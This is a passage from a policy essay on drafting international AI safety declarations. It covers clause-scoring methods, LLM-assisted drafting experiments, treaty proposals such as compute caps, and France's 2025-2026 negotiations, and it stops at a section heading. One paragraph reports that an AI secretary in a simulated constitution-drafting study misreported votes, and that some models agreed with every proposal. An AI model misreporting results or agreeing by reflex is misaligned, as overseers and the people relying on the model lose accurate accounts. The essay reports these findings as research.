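States can exaggerate their objections. Under the minimum-total rule, A could score compute access 10 instead of 7, raising that provision's total to 14 and tying it with incident reporting. Heinrich breaks ties in favour of the option with the lowest individual scores, so incident reporting would win and A would get a text it can sign. But B, which dislikes incident reporting and does not mind compute access, could reverse the result by raising its score for incident reporting from 6 to 10. The minimum-maximum rule is even easier to manipulate, because a single score can decide which provision wins. If B raised its score for incident reporting from 6 to 8, compute access would take the third place.

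Heinrich warns that people who score everything 0 or 10 give the group no information and leave the decision to others. That is good advice against giving many tens, but a single exaggerated score can benefit the scorer, as A's did.

One remedy is to require any state that scores a clause 7 or more to submit wording that would bring its score down to 3. A state with a real concern can usually do this. A state that is bluffing has to either write a concession or admit that no wording would satisfy it, and both are useful to the chair. This remedy is better than giving each state the same number of points to distribute. A's honest scores add up to 31 and C's to 8, so with equal points A would have to hide real objections or C would have to invent some.

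Vague clauses also have an unfair advantage. The shared principles clause scores 0 with all five states, quite possibly because it requires nothing of them. Voting by veto does not solve this. If the states take turns, from A to E, to strike out the remaining clause they most dislike, they remove the development limit, independent testing, compute access, incident reporting and exchange of test methods, in that order, leaving only shared principles.

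Dialogforum Passau's *Systemisches Konsensieren* (2019), a set of slides for a Bavarian road-planning forum, explicitly states that systemic consensing aims for the broadest possible acceptance, not the most far-reaching solution. This aim suits a town choosing between road layouts, because even the least controversial layout gives it a road. In a declaration, though, the least controversial provisions may only express good intentions.

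The chair can reduce the problem by scoring only clauses that state who will do what, and by when. Shared principles would move to the preamble, where they do no harm. In the example, this leaves incident reporting and the exchange of test methods as the only operative clauses that all five states would sign. Estimating each clause's effect on risk would help further, but it requires a separate set of scores.

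A third problem is that scoring each clause separately misses how a state's objection to one clause can depend on another. State A might lower its objection score for compute access from 7 to 3 if the text also included incident reporting, because it would then hear about misuse of the computing power it shared.

They can also mislead when states care about the whole burden of a text and not just its worst clause. Suppose each state simply adds up its scores for the three clauses:

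| Text | A | B | C | D | E | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, test methods, compute access | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 17 | 9 |
| Principles, test methods, incident reporting | 6 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 9 |

The highest burden is now 9 in both cases, so the text with incident reporting has lost its advantage under the minimum-maximum rule.

States should therefore score complete texts. They could score every possible text when choosing three of six clauses, since there are only 20 combinations, but choosing ten of 30 gives over 30 million. With that many, the chair would have to use the clause scores to shortlist perhaps five or six drafts, then have the states score those alongside "no text".

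Every state also counts equally, although State A may be home to most frontier developers and State C to none. States could weight the scores to correct for this, but they would first have to agree on the weights, and few governments would accept a tenth of a neighbour's weight.

In a more practical method, the sponsors first decide which states must sign. They drop every clause that any of these states would refuse, then choose the remaining clause with the lowest total score. If refusal begins at 7 and both A and B must sign, they choose incident reporting. If A's signature is not essential, they should choose compute access, which totals 4 among the other states, compared with 10 for incident reporting. But if A controls most of the chips, the signatories will have promised poorer states access they cannot provide.

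The last weakness is that governments keep their real limits secret. In the example, the text has three clauses if B refuses at 7 but only two if it refuses at 6, and B gains nothing by telling the others that it would tolerate a 6. B's delegate may not know the limit either, because ministers often decide it only when they see the final draft.

The best available remedy is for states to give their scores in confidence to a facilitator, who shows the others only the revised draft. Munderfing's residents scored anonymously, but anonymity protects 42 people better than it protects five states. Everyone would guess who had given compute access a 7, so the facilitator should not publish even the totals. Delegations would need to trust the facilitator a lot, which may be difficult at the UN, where facilitators are usually ambassadors of member states. Even then, it is safer to treat a score near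 the limit as a reason for a private conversation than as a fact. In this example, the facilitator would first talk to B about incident reporting.

### Drafting with language models

Chairs could also use software to write compromises for states to score. Researchers have tested this idea with members of the public, simulated voters and AI characters, but none of these experiments closely resembles bargaining between governments.

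The best-known experiments used the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024. British participants gave their opinions on divisive subjects such as Brexit and immigration. The system drafted a group statement, participants criticised it, and the system revised it, much as a mediator does with a single negotiating text. According to the summary in *From Divergence to Consensus* (Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles, 2025), the system's statements were more effective at winning agreement than those of human mediators, were clearer and more informative, and did not alienate the minority.

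The participants were real people who disagreed, so the experiments resemble diplomacy more than most later work does. But they spoke only for themselves. Agreeing with a paragraph about immigration committed them to nothing, and they had little reason to hide what they would accept. A delegate, by contrast, has instructions, a government that must defend the text at home, and often an alternative to agreeing.

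Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles built a chat platform where a language model acts as facilitator. Users answer a question and the model proposes a consensus statement. If someone rejects it, the model asks why and then chooses one of five strategies: clarifying a misunderstanding, summarising the discussion, stressing common ground, proposing a compromise or reframing the question. It then writes a new proposal, and the cycle repeats until everyone accepts or the discussion ends. Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles compared ChatGPT 4.0, Mistral Large 2 and AI21's Jamba-Instruct. ChatGPT 4.0 needed the fewest rounds and produced the statements closest to users' opinions. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

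The topics were climate action, education, health and clean water, which are less contentious than export controls or the inspection of data centres. The researchers measured success by cosine similarity, which compares texts after a program has turned them into lists of numbers. This measure also suits diplomacy poorly, because two clauses that differ only in "will" and "may" would probably look almost identical, even though delegations can argue over that difference for days.

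In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025) simulated groups of 10 to 1,000 agents, without human participants. Each agent had an ideal sentence of at most 15 words about how to deal with global warming. At each step, a mediator program picked two coalitions, asked GPT-3.5 for ten sentences combining their positions, and proposed the one closest to the weighted average of the two positions. In the basic version, agents accepted a proposal if it was closer to their ideal than the status quo was, and the process stopped once a majority supported the same sentence.

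With the best prompt, this took 4.8 rounds on average. It took 7.5 rounds when the model wrote only one sentence each time, and 41.8 when it wrote random sentences, which is a weak baseline. The modest lesson is that a chair could ask for several versions of a compromise and choose between them.

The simulation assumes that the mediator knows every agent's ideal point, while a real chair spends much of the negotiation trying to learn them. Briman and colleagues leave agents who misreport their preferences to future work. They found that some runs never reached a majority when agents rejected anything worse than the status quo and a coalition's members could move only if enough of them approved. Governments in a disciplined bloc behave roughly this way. The simulation also required only a majority to agree, so it does not show how to win over the last objector.

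In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had AI characters draft a constitution for an imaginary nation of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, one language model played all the roles, including an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian and a neutral secretary. The debaters proposed articles independently, responded to an anonymised list of them and made final arguments. The secretary then wrote the text, and each debater voted for or against every provision. The sessions produced 627 clauses and 3,447 votes.

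Half the sessions included an authoritarian character, the "Hegemon", to oppose the others. It voted against provisions 25 per cent of the time, but one dissenter could not defeat anything under majority rule. The mix of themes was much the same in the sessions without it. In two of the six model families, the Hegemon voted for everything. Researchers who use AI characters to rehearse a negotiation could therefore mistake a model's tendency to agree for a successful compromise.

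The secretary also misreported some votes and gave too much influence to whichever character spoke first. That character, an expert on digital rights, supplied 36 per cent of the clauses with a traceable origin, while most of the others supplied around 15 per cent each. Like human drafters, the models also tended to use vague wording. Of 86 clauses on shutting down an AI agent, 27 called for due process or some form of adjudication without naming anyone to carry it out.

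This experiment is the furthest from a negotiation between governments, because one model spoke for all sides and none of them had anything to lose. The votes were yes or no, so they did not measure how strongly anyone objected. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that such drafting can assist human lawmakers but not replace them.

Even a model that only assists may not be neutral. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers on UN resolutions with governments' votes and finds that even a model built by an American company can end up far from the American position. One reason is that a model's answers may favor the substance of a resolution, such as a right to food, while the United States objects to the General Assembly defining that right. An American delegate would have good reason to distrust a first draft from such a model.

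A facilitator could still use a model for a narrower job. In the example, B's objection to incident reporting is the main obstacle to a third clause. The facilitator could find out privately why B objects, have the model write ten versions of the clause that address B's concern, and let all five states score them. Delegates would still decide what they can accept, and the facilitator would not have to tell the model which state had objected or how strongly.

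## Choosing provisions by their expected effect

In effectiveness-first selection, drafters choose clauses by how much each would reduce a stated risk, and only then look for signatories. A chair who instead picks the clauses that draw the least objection may end up with the least effective ones.

### From a risk to a list of signatories

The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the risk. "Unsafe AI" is too broad to guide anyone. "A small group uses an AI model to build a biological weapon" is narrow enough for drafters to ask how a measure would prevent it.
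2. List the measures that would reduce it, including those that no government supports yet.
3. Estimate how much each measure would achieve if everyone relevant carried it out.
4. Check that others could observe whether a state or company complies.
5. Ask whose participation the measure cannot do without, and talk to them first.

In the fourth step, drafters can change the measure. From 1954, governments tried for over twenty years to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, with little success. In 1978 they began to require separate ballast tanks instead, and nearly all owners complied, although the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, retell this case and stress that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator some $20,000 a day. It surely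 also helped that tanks are easier to inspect than discharges in mid-ocean. A drafter of AI clauses might likewise prefer "publish the test report before release" to "test adequately".

In the fifth step, which states need to take part depends on the measure. A limit on frontier training requires every state that hosts a capable developer, while tracking new AI chips might require only the few countries that make the chips or the machines used to produce them.

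### Depth, participation and compliance

A drafter can compare texts with a rough formula:

> effect = depth × participation × compliance

**Depth** is how much the text would reduce the risk if every relevant state carried it out, compared with what those states would do anyway. This adapts Downs and colleagues' definition of a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A clause that asks companies to keep publishing safety policies they already publish therefore has almost no depth.

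**Participation** is the signatories' share of whatever creates the risk, which can differ greatly from their share of the world's countries. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took effect in 1989 with only 29 countries and the European Community, but they accounted for 82 per cent of the world's consumption of the chemicals it restricted, according to Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*

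**Compliance** is the share of the promised action that the signatories actually take.

Because the three terms multiply, a text with 90 signatories and no depth scores zero, and so does a perfect text that nobody signs.

The formula is crude. Under it, half the participation always yields half the benefit, but a limit on training may achieve almost nothing until the last capable developer accepts it, while an exchange of test methods helps even if only two states take part. The formula also omits the value of a signature as a signal. Companies may prepare for regulation because many governments have called a risk serious, even if those governments have promised nothing. It rates only the text as signed, although states sometimes strengthen a weak text later.

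### Three proposals that start from the risk

Researchers have written several AI agreements in roughly this order. The three below are proposed treaties that no government has adopted.

The most demanding proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects AI to cause human extinction if developers continue on their present course. They warn that someone could build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all intellectual tasks, before anyone knows how to control it.

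Their main measure is a cap on the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The cap is low, since two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, used four to five times as much computation.

A cap alone would become less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls to about a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would fall below the monitoring threshold of 10²² in a little over four years. They therefore restrict research on training methods as well. They also want any cluster of chips more powerful than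 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility that inspectors can enter.

When drafters choose provisions by their expected effect, they keep adding measures, because each one closes a gap that another leaves open. Each addition also gives some government a new reason to refuse.

They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The United States and China would therefore be the first members of the council that runs the agreement, and amendments would need every member's consent. The two countries would encourage other states to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, or pressure them with sanctions.

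The proposal acknowledges that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and some governments could abuse the powers to monitor chips and researchers. It also acknowledges that the political will to adopt it does not exist.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a less demanding, "conditional" treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Companies could keep developing models above a computation threshold unless a government safety institute found the risk unacceptable, in which case the state would have to ensure that they paused. The institutes would set the threshold and test models during development. Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and management, and cloud providers would identify their customers and report how much computation each customer used.

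They too write that the treaty would need the United States and China to be effective. But they also identify measures that a government could introduce fairly soon without either country: the security and management audits, the reporting by cloud providers, and incident reports. Their case for incident reports is partly political, because people may accept strict measures only after concrete harm, and governments need a record of that harm.

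The third proposal is about when states that limit AI development can relax the limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at arms control and environmental treaties from 1922 to 2017 and found that none defines what states must achieve before the treaty ends. They mostly define how a dissatisfied state may leave.

Finke then graded possible conditions for relaxing a limit. Anyone can verify that a fixed period has run out, but that is weak evidence that the risk has fallen. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness would track the risk much better, but states would argue about whether it had happened. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation proposes the conditions. If the parties cannot agree on them by the end of the five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse.

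The proposals differ most on withdrawal. Finke would let a state leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Four months is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. Scher and colleagues want an agreement of unlimited duration, with 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state would remove or disable its large clusters. Finke's version is probably easier to sign, but it is also easier to abandon, and if one major power left, the others would have little reason to stay.

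### What a declaration can borrow

A declaration cannot impose a ban, admit inspectors or authorise sanctions, which rules out most of the first proposal. But Scher and colleagues also outline a possible path to their treaty, starting with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese heads of state. The leaders would promise, among other things, not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Next, they would set up secure channels between senior officials, confidentially describe their most consequential AI systems to each other once a year, and give notice before major training runs.

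The table adapts clauses from all three proposals. The wording in the middle column is invented.

| Treaty clause | Version for a declaration | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| States ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and admit inspectors (Scher and colleagues) | Governments intend to notify each other before training runs above an agreed size. | Nobody has to stop, and nobody can inspect. |
| States pause development when a safety institute finds the risk unacceptable (Scholefield and colleagues) | Governments intend to ask developers for access to models before deployment, and to publish how many agreed. | The institute cannot stop a model. |
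| Cloud providers identify customers and report their use of computation (Scholefield and colleagues) | Governments intend to propose such rules at home by a stated date. | A parliament may reject the rules. |
| Companies report incidents of harm (Scholefield and colleagues) | Governments intend to name a contact point and share serious incident reports through it. | Companies may hide incidents unless the law at home requires reports. |
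| Limits last five years while an organisation drafts the conditions for relaxing them (Finke) | Signatories will meet on a stated date to strengthen, keep or drop each clause. | There are no limits to relax. |

Every clause in the middle column commits governments to something they can do themselves. Notification of training runs looks like the most useful one for the United States and China. It takes little effort, and each side can already check the other to some extent through satellite images and other intelligence.

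### Who disputes the estimates

Drafters have no measurements for scoring these clauses. People disagree about how large the risk is, at what level a limit should apply, and whether the tests work.

In a 2023 survey, 38 per cent of people who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues use this result to argue for a halt, but most respondents gave a lower figure. A government that dismisses existential risk, as Kratsios did, would judge the expected effect of a development limit to be zero, or negative because of the benefits forgone.

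In the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, the thresholds at which regulation would begin run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵, and President Biden's revoked executive order used 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues call their own numbers a "best guess" and acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Some researchers, including Sara Hooker, doubt that computation is a good enough proxy for risk, because its link with capability is only an observed pattern.

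Britain's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, a researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, adds that a model that scores poorly on a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that scores well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. A clause that requires tests could therefore have much less effect than its supporters assume, unless it also specifies what happens after a bad result.

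Other critics accept that strict treaties would help but doubt that enough states would join. Klein and Patrick, for example, expect short-term progress to come from non-binding agreements and the spread of norms, because rivalry between the major powers makes a treaty unlikely. These critics dispute the participation term in the formula, which advocates of strict treaties tend to estimate by assuming that leaders will come to share their fears.

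Experts from several countries can separately score each clause's expected effect, and the drafter can check whether the best text changes between their lowest and highest scores. If it stays the same, the drafter can choose that text without first settling the disagreement over scores.

### Whether depth costs signatories

A good record of treaty compliance may only mean that states have promised little. Downs and colleagues made this argument in reply to scholars who had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties without any threat of punishment, and who concluded that enforcement hardly matters. They compared states to a school orchestra that makes as few mistakes as before after a cut in rehearsals, but perhaps only because it now plays easier pieces.

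A model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent supports this argument. The deeper the cut they agree on, the more each can gain by cheating, and this gain grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A cut of 5 per cent holds if the victim retaliates for two periods. Permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of about 37 per cent, and nothing can sustain a deeper one. The exact figures depend on the payoffs chosen, but the direction should hold wherever cheating pays more as promises grow. The only penalty for breaking a declaration is embarrassment, so the argument implies that a deep one will rarely last if its signatories gain by breaking it.

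They suggest that one solution is to admit only states that will seldom need to break the rules. They then ask whether governments must sometimes choose between tackling a problem aggressively and building a wide community of states, and answer, "We do not know."

In 1994, the economist Scott Barrett had reached a bleaker result about self-enforcing agreements, which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He found that such an agreement can keep many members only when full cooperation would bring them little more than no cooperation.

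An invented case with 20 identical states shows why. A state that adopts a safety measure loses 10 units, and every state, including that one, gains 4. No state adopts the measure alone, because it would lose 10 to gain 4. Three states can adopt it together, since each gives up 10 and receives 12. If one of them leaves, the other two would each give up 10 to receive 8, so they stop, and the state that left loses its net gain of 2. In a group of four, each member has a net gain of 6, but it would gain 12 by leaving, because the other three would continue. So only three states adopt the measure, although each of the 20 would have a net gain of 70 if all of them did.

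If the benefit is only 0.55, it takes 19 states to make the measure worthwhile, so almost everyone joins, but even full cooperation is worth just 1 to each. Unlike Underdal's reluctant state, which dislikes the text, Barrett's states all want it to succeed but would rather let the others contribute.

Gilligan argues that the supposed trade-off between a treaty's breadth and depth often comes from a hidden assumption that all members must follow the same policy. In an earlier model by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 11 states are ordered from most to least cooperative, and the members vote on one policy for all. If all 11 join, they adopt the sixth state's preferred policy. If only the five most cooperative join, they adopt the third state's, which makes the treaty deeper.

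Treaties often set different duties for different members, as the Kyoto Protocol did for greenhouse gases. Gilligan therefore modelled five states that bargain over pollution and may each accept a different level. Without an agreement, four of them would emit 1 each and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. One of the four makes the proposal.

| Treaty | Proposer emits | Each of the other three emits | Fifth state emits | Total |
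|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five states | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |
| Without the fifth state | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 3.47 |

The fifth state, which is the least willing, cuts its pollution by only a third, but that is enough to persuade the other three to cut theirs much further. Including it therefore makes the treaty both broader and deeper.

Gilligan excluded free-riding from the model by assuming that the whole proposal fails if one invited state refuses. The fifth state would prefer to stay outside while the others cut, and it could do so in an AI declaration with open endorsement. Barrett's free-riding problem therefore remains even if Gilligan is right about the voting model.

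Separate duties also take longer to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, argue that tailoring agreements to each state avoids giving some states more incentive than they need, but multiplies the effort of making the deals. A host with two days and 80 delegations can hardly write 80 sets of duties, so it is more realistic to divide states into two or three classes and write duties for each.

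"Depth" may be too simple a word. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call the usual trade-off "probably misleading" because agreements can be deep in several ways, such as in how specific their duties are. The study *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* separates what members of the world trade system promised from how much their trade grew. In an AI declaration, a precise duty to report incidents might lose fewer signatories than a vague duty to control dangerous models, even though the vague duty sounds more cautious.

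### Starting broad and deepening later

Drafters can also try to avoid the trade-off by negotiating in stages. In a framework convention, states first agree on an aim, general duties and a process, then add specific duties in later protocols. Scholefield and colleagues report that José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend a framework convention for AI because it could cover several subjects and set firmer duties wherever states already have the political will and technical knowledge.

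Supporters often cite the ozone agreements as a success. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, states agreed mainly to study the problem and made no binding cuts. Two years later they negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts. Research on trade agreements gives some reason to expect this pattern elsewhere. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large groups make shallower agreements at first because their preferences differ, but they expect this trade-off between size and depth to disappear in follow-up agreements.

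The second step may never come. Downs and colleagues called the Mediterranean Plan "an embarrassing failure". Coastal states reached consensus on it by removing any meaningful limit on dumping and leaving the rest without enforcement, and by the mid-1990s pollution had increased. A government under pressure to act can also cite the framework it has signed as proof that it is acting.

The speed of AI development makes this worse. Finke notes that ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, which gave states time to study it first, while AI capabilities grow exponentially. Finke proposes reversing the order, so that limits apply from the start and states postpone only the rules for relaxing them. But a state that is reluctant to accept limits now has no obvious reason to change its mind because those rules will be decided later.

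Villalobos and Maas advise listing the intended protocols in the first text, with a date for negotiating each. A declaration could do the same in one sentence, such as "Signatories will begin talks on independent testing by June 2027." A state that opposes testing will object to that sentence too, so the drafter can judge from its response whether stronger commitments are a real prospect later.

### The five states again

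In the example from the previous section, five states chose three of six clauses, and each refused any text with a clause it gave a resistance score of 7 or more. Suppose experts now estimate how much each clause would reduce the risk if all five states carried it out:

| Clause | Effect | States that refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | 1 | None |
| Exchange of test methods | 3 | None |
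| Incident reporting | 6 | None |
| Independent pre-deployment testing | 8 | A, B |
| Compute access for poorer states | 2 | A |
| Verified development limit | 10 | A, B |

State A has 60 per cent of the group's frontier capability, B has 25, C has 5, D has 8 and E has 2. These shares measure participation. With full compliance, the three ways of choosing give these results:

| Method | Clauses | Signatories | Depth × participation | Effect |
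|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Principles, test methods, incident reporting | All five | 10 × 100% | 10 |
| Lowest total objection | Principles, test methods, compute access | B, C, D, E | 6 × 40% | 2.4 |
| Highest effect per clause | Incident reporting, independent testing, development limit | C, D, E | 24 × 15% | 3.6 |

The third text is by far the deepest, but it achieves only about a third as much as the consensus text because the three states that sign it do little that it would restrain. A drafter who estimated effects without asking whose participation was indispensable would still choose it. Asking that question as well would lead the drafter to the consensus text, which scores highest of all 20 possible texts.

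This ranking depends heavily on compliance. If C, D and E keep all their promises, their coalition achieves more than the consensus text once compliance with that text falls below 36 per cent, since 10 × 36% = 3.6. Compliance has to be weighted by each state's capability. If A is the only signatory to ignore the consensus text, the text still achieves 4. If A and D both ignore it, it achieves 3.2, which is less than the small coalition achieves.

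A provision's effect also depends on existing law. If A's law already requires its companies to report incidents, the reporting clause adds nothing in A. The consensus text is then worth 6.4 instead of 10, and the coalition overtakes it at 56 per cent compliance.

The development limit is the most doubtful entry. The formula counts 15 per cent of the limit's effect, but a limit that leaves A and B free to continue may achieve nothing. Without it, the coalition's text is worth 14 × 15% = 2.1. Someone who fears extinction could object that a score of 10 is far too low for a measure that might prevent it. But even if a limit on 15 per cent of capability does 15 per cent of the good, it would have to score about 53 for the coalition's text to beat the consensus text. Adding up the clauses' scores is also a simplification, since incident reports may be worth more to states that also share test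 methods.

A's signature would change the result most. If B joined the coalition, the coalition's text would achieve 9.6, slightly less than the consensus text. If A joined without B, the text would achieve 18.

Giving different states different duties also helps. If A and B accept the three consensus clauses, worth 10 × 85% = 8.5, and C, D and E accept the three most effective ones, worth 3.6, the total is 12.1, or 10.6 if the coalition's development limit achieves nothing. But C, D and E scored their objections to a limit that would bind everyone, and they may object more strongly to one that exempts A and B.

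The drafter could do better still by going back to A and B with a weaker testing clause. Suppose this clause had half the effect of the original, for example because each government chose the testers for its own companies. If it replaced shared principles and all five states still signed, the text would be worth 3 + 6 + 4 = 13.

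## What drafters do when a major state refuses

When a major state will not accept a text, the drafters have roughly five options. They can weaken the clause it dislikes, move that clause to an annex or an optional track, publish without that state, let the chair issue a summary, or start a smaller coalition, ideally one that others can join later. France, as host or chair, tried all of these on AI and digital policy between February 2025 and November 2026.

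How drafters should respond depends on what the state objects to. It may dislike a phrase, a proposed body, some of the other signatories or the entire subject, and rewording helps only with the first two.

### Weakening the clause or moving it

The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026 after months of negotiation. France wanted to address the environmental impact of digital technology, but even naming the topic was a "red line" for the United States, French officials said in Boursorama's *IA, cybersécurité, mineurs* (2026). In the final text, the ministers instead recognised that wider use of AI will put more pressure on electricity grids, according to Boursorama's *Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique* (2026). All seven governments could accept that wording, presumably because the United States is also concerned about strained grids.

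On AI security, the ministers acknowledged that AI systems may present certain risks and promised to deal with them in a way that favours innovation. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said she had got the Americans to recognise that the subject needed discussing, which they had not accepted when the talks began. The ministers also agreed, according to the copy of their text from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, to "initiate discussions" under France's presidency with the OECD and members of an international network of government testing bodies.

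Weakening a clause keeps every signature and keeps the reluctant state in the talks, but the declaration loses substance. It makes the most sense when the weaker wording starts a process, as the promise of discussions did here.

Drafters can preserve more of a disputed clause by moving it to an annex. The ministers published four annexes alongside their main declaration, one for each theme. Before the meeting, France saw a risk that the annex on sustainable technology would lack signatures. Because the annex was separate, a refusal to sign it would have damaged only that part of the package.

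Drafters can also offer an optional track for states that won't sign the main text. Britain declined the main statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, but signed an agreement there on cybersecurity and joined a Coalition for Sustainable AI, according to eWeek. This let the host keep Britain involved in part of the work. However, a reluctant state can cite the easier track when asked about the commitments it avoided.

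### Publishing without the refuser: Paris, February 2025

France and India co-hosted the 2025 Paris summit and published its statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI without US or British signatures, though China signed. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries signed, while HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports 64 signatories, including bodies such as the African Union Commission.

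Washington did not give an exact reason for refusing. The Week's *Paris AI Summit* cites a Financial Times report that "language around multilateralism" had put the Americans off. They may have objected to the priority of "reinforcing international co-operation to promote co-ordination in international governance", which the newspaper quoted in a report that Unique Tokens reposted as *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. The signatories also described their policy standards as "in line with international frameworks", in the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). This language would not have bound the United States, but other governments could have quoted it later.

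Vice-President JD Vance raised broader complaints in his speech at the summit. He attacked "excessive regulation" by the EU, according to Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025). He also criticised two existing EU laws, on online platforms and personal data, and warned against working with authoritarian governments, which eWeek took as a reference to China. The drafters could have deleted the phrases about international governance, but rewording the declaration would not have changed EU law or removed China from the list of signatories.

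Britain gave a different reason. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address AI's threat to national security, according to LB.ua's *США та Британія відмовились підписати комюніке саміту* (2025), citing The Guardian. Another official told The Guardian that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in UK national interests".

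If both governments meant what they said, no single edit could have satisfied them, because the Americans apparently wanted less about global governance and the British wanted more clarity on it. Critics in Britain suspected that their government's stated reason was a pretext and accused Prime Minister Keir Starmer of trying to please the new American administration. He may have been, but drafters still have to respond to the stated objection, because offering a change that meets it is the only way to find out whether it was sincere.

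Publishing anyway preserved the French and Indian text and around 60 signatures. It also denied the refusers a veto, which is of some use at the next summit. But France lost their signatures without getting a strong text in return. The physicist Max Tegmark, who spoke at the summit, called the statement's neglect of safety a "huge step backwards". According to Tech Brew (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit "a missed opportunity". RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* called it a setback for the management of AI risk.

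The hosts had largely chosen to talk about investment rather than safety, so efforts to keep American support do not explain the weak text. But drafters in any negotiation who soften a text to win over one state risk ending up with a weaker text and still not getting that state's signature. If there is time, they should remove the concessions before publishing. The remaining states would have to approve the stronger wording, and some may have privately welcomed the concessions.

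### A chair's summary: the G7 in October 2026

In the G7, one member's refusal blocks any joint text. In September and October 2026, Le Hénanff held two ministerial meetings to win support for a high-level group that would test the most advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. The United States declined. Politico Europe reported this from her testimony to the French Senate on 4 November, as relayed in UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026).

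*Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία* (2026), a Greek report in To Pontiki, quotes more of what she told the senators. She said the Americans were not prepared at this stage to issue a joint statement with the other six members, and had asked them to wait for the results of an American assessment. A White House official told Politico that the body France proposed had no clear remit and would create unnecessary bureaucracy. He pointed to President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which brings government and industry together.

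France could have answered the complaint about the remit by defining the group's tasks more narrowly or by giving them to existing officials. The G7 leaders had taken the second approach in June, when they issued a joint statement at their Evian summit asking finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. But the request to wait suggests that Washington also did not want to settle the substance yet, and better drafting would not have changed that.

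France instead published a chair's summary, a text that a chair can issue without the other members' approval when participants do not agree on a joint one. After a virtual meeting of technology ministers on 20 October, the French presidency recorded that the ministers had considered closer coordination on identifying risks, sharing information about incidents, and a dedicated high-level group.

The summary kept the proposal on record. France can return to it without having to show that the G7 has discussed it, and the United States did not have to accept it or veto it in public. But the summary commits no government, including those that may have been willing to join. A statement by six named countries would have identified the willing governments, although France would have had to drop the G7's name and openly isolate the United States.

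A summary is also poor material for later drafters. If it records only that ministers "considered" an idea, drafters cannot reuse that as agreed language. Quoting from a summary can also cause disputes. In November, other states accused Russia of using the Global Dialogue's summary selectively.

Le Hénanff proposed to resume the talks in December, but no report of them had appeared by 3 December. She has good reason to hurry, because the United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will set the agenda. Secretary of State Marco Rubio arrived in Paris on 9 November for a meeting of G7 foreign ministers and said he would promote an "innovation agenda" for superintelligence, according to *Рубио привёз на G7 повестку Трампа* (2026). The French programme for the same meeting listed AI security. The ministers did issue a joint text, according to France Diplomatie's *Joint declaration following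 the G7 Foreign Ministers Meeting in Paris* (2026), so the Americans had not given up on G7 declarations in general.

Le Hénanff said that in the meantime France would pursue the matter with other Europeans, using INESIA, its national AI evaluation institute, and Inria, a public research institute for digital science.

### A coalition with an open list: the Call for Control

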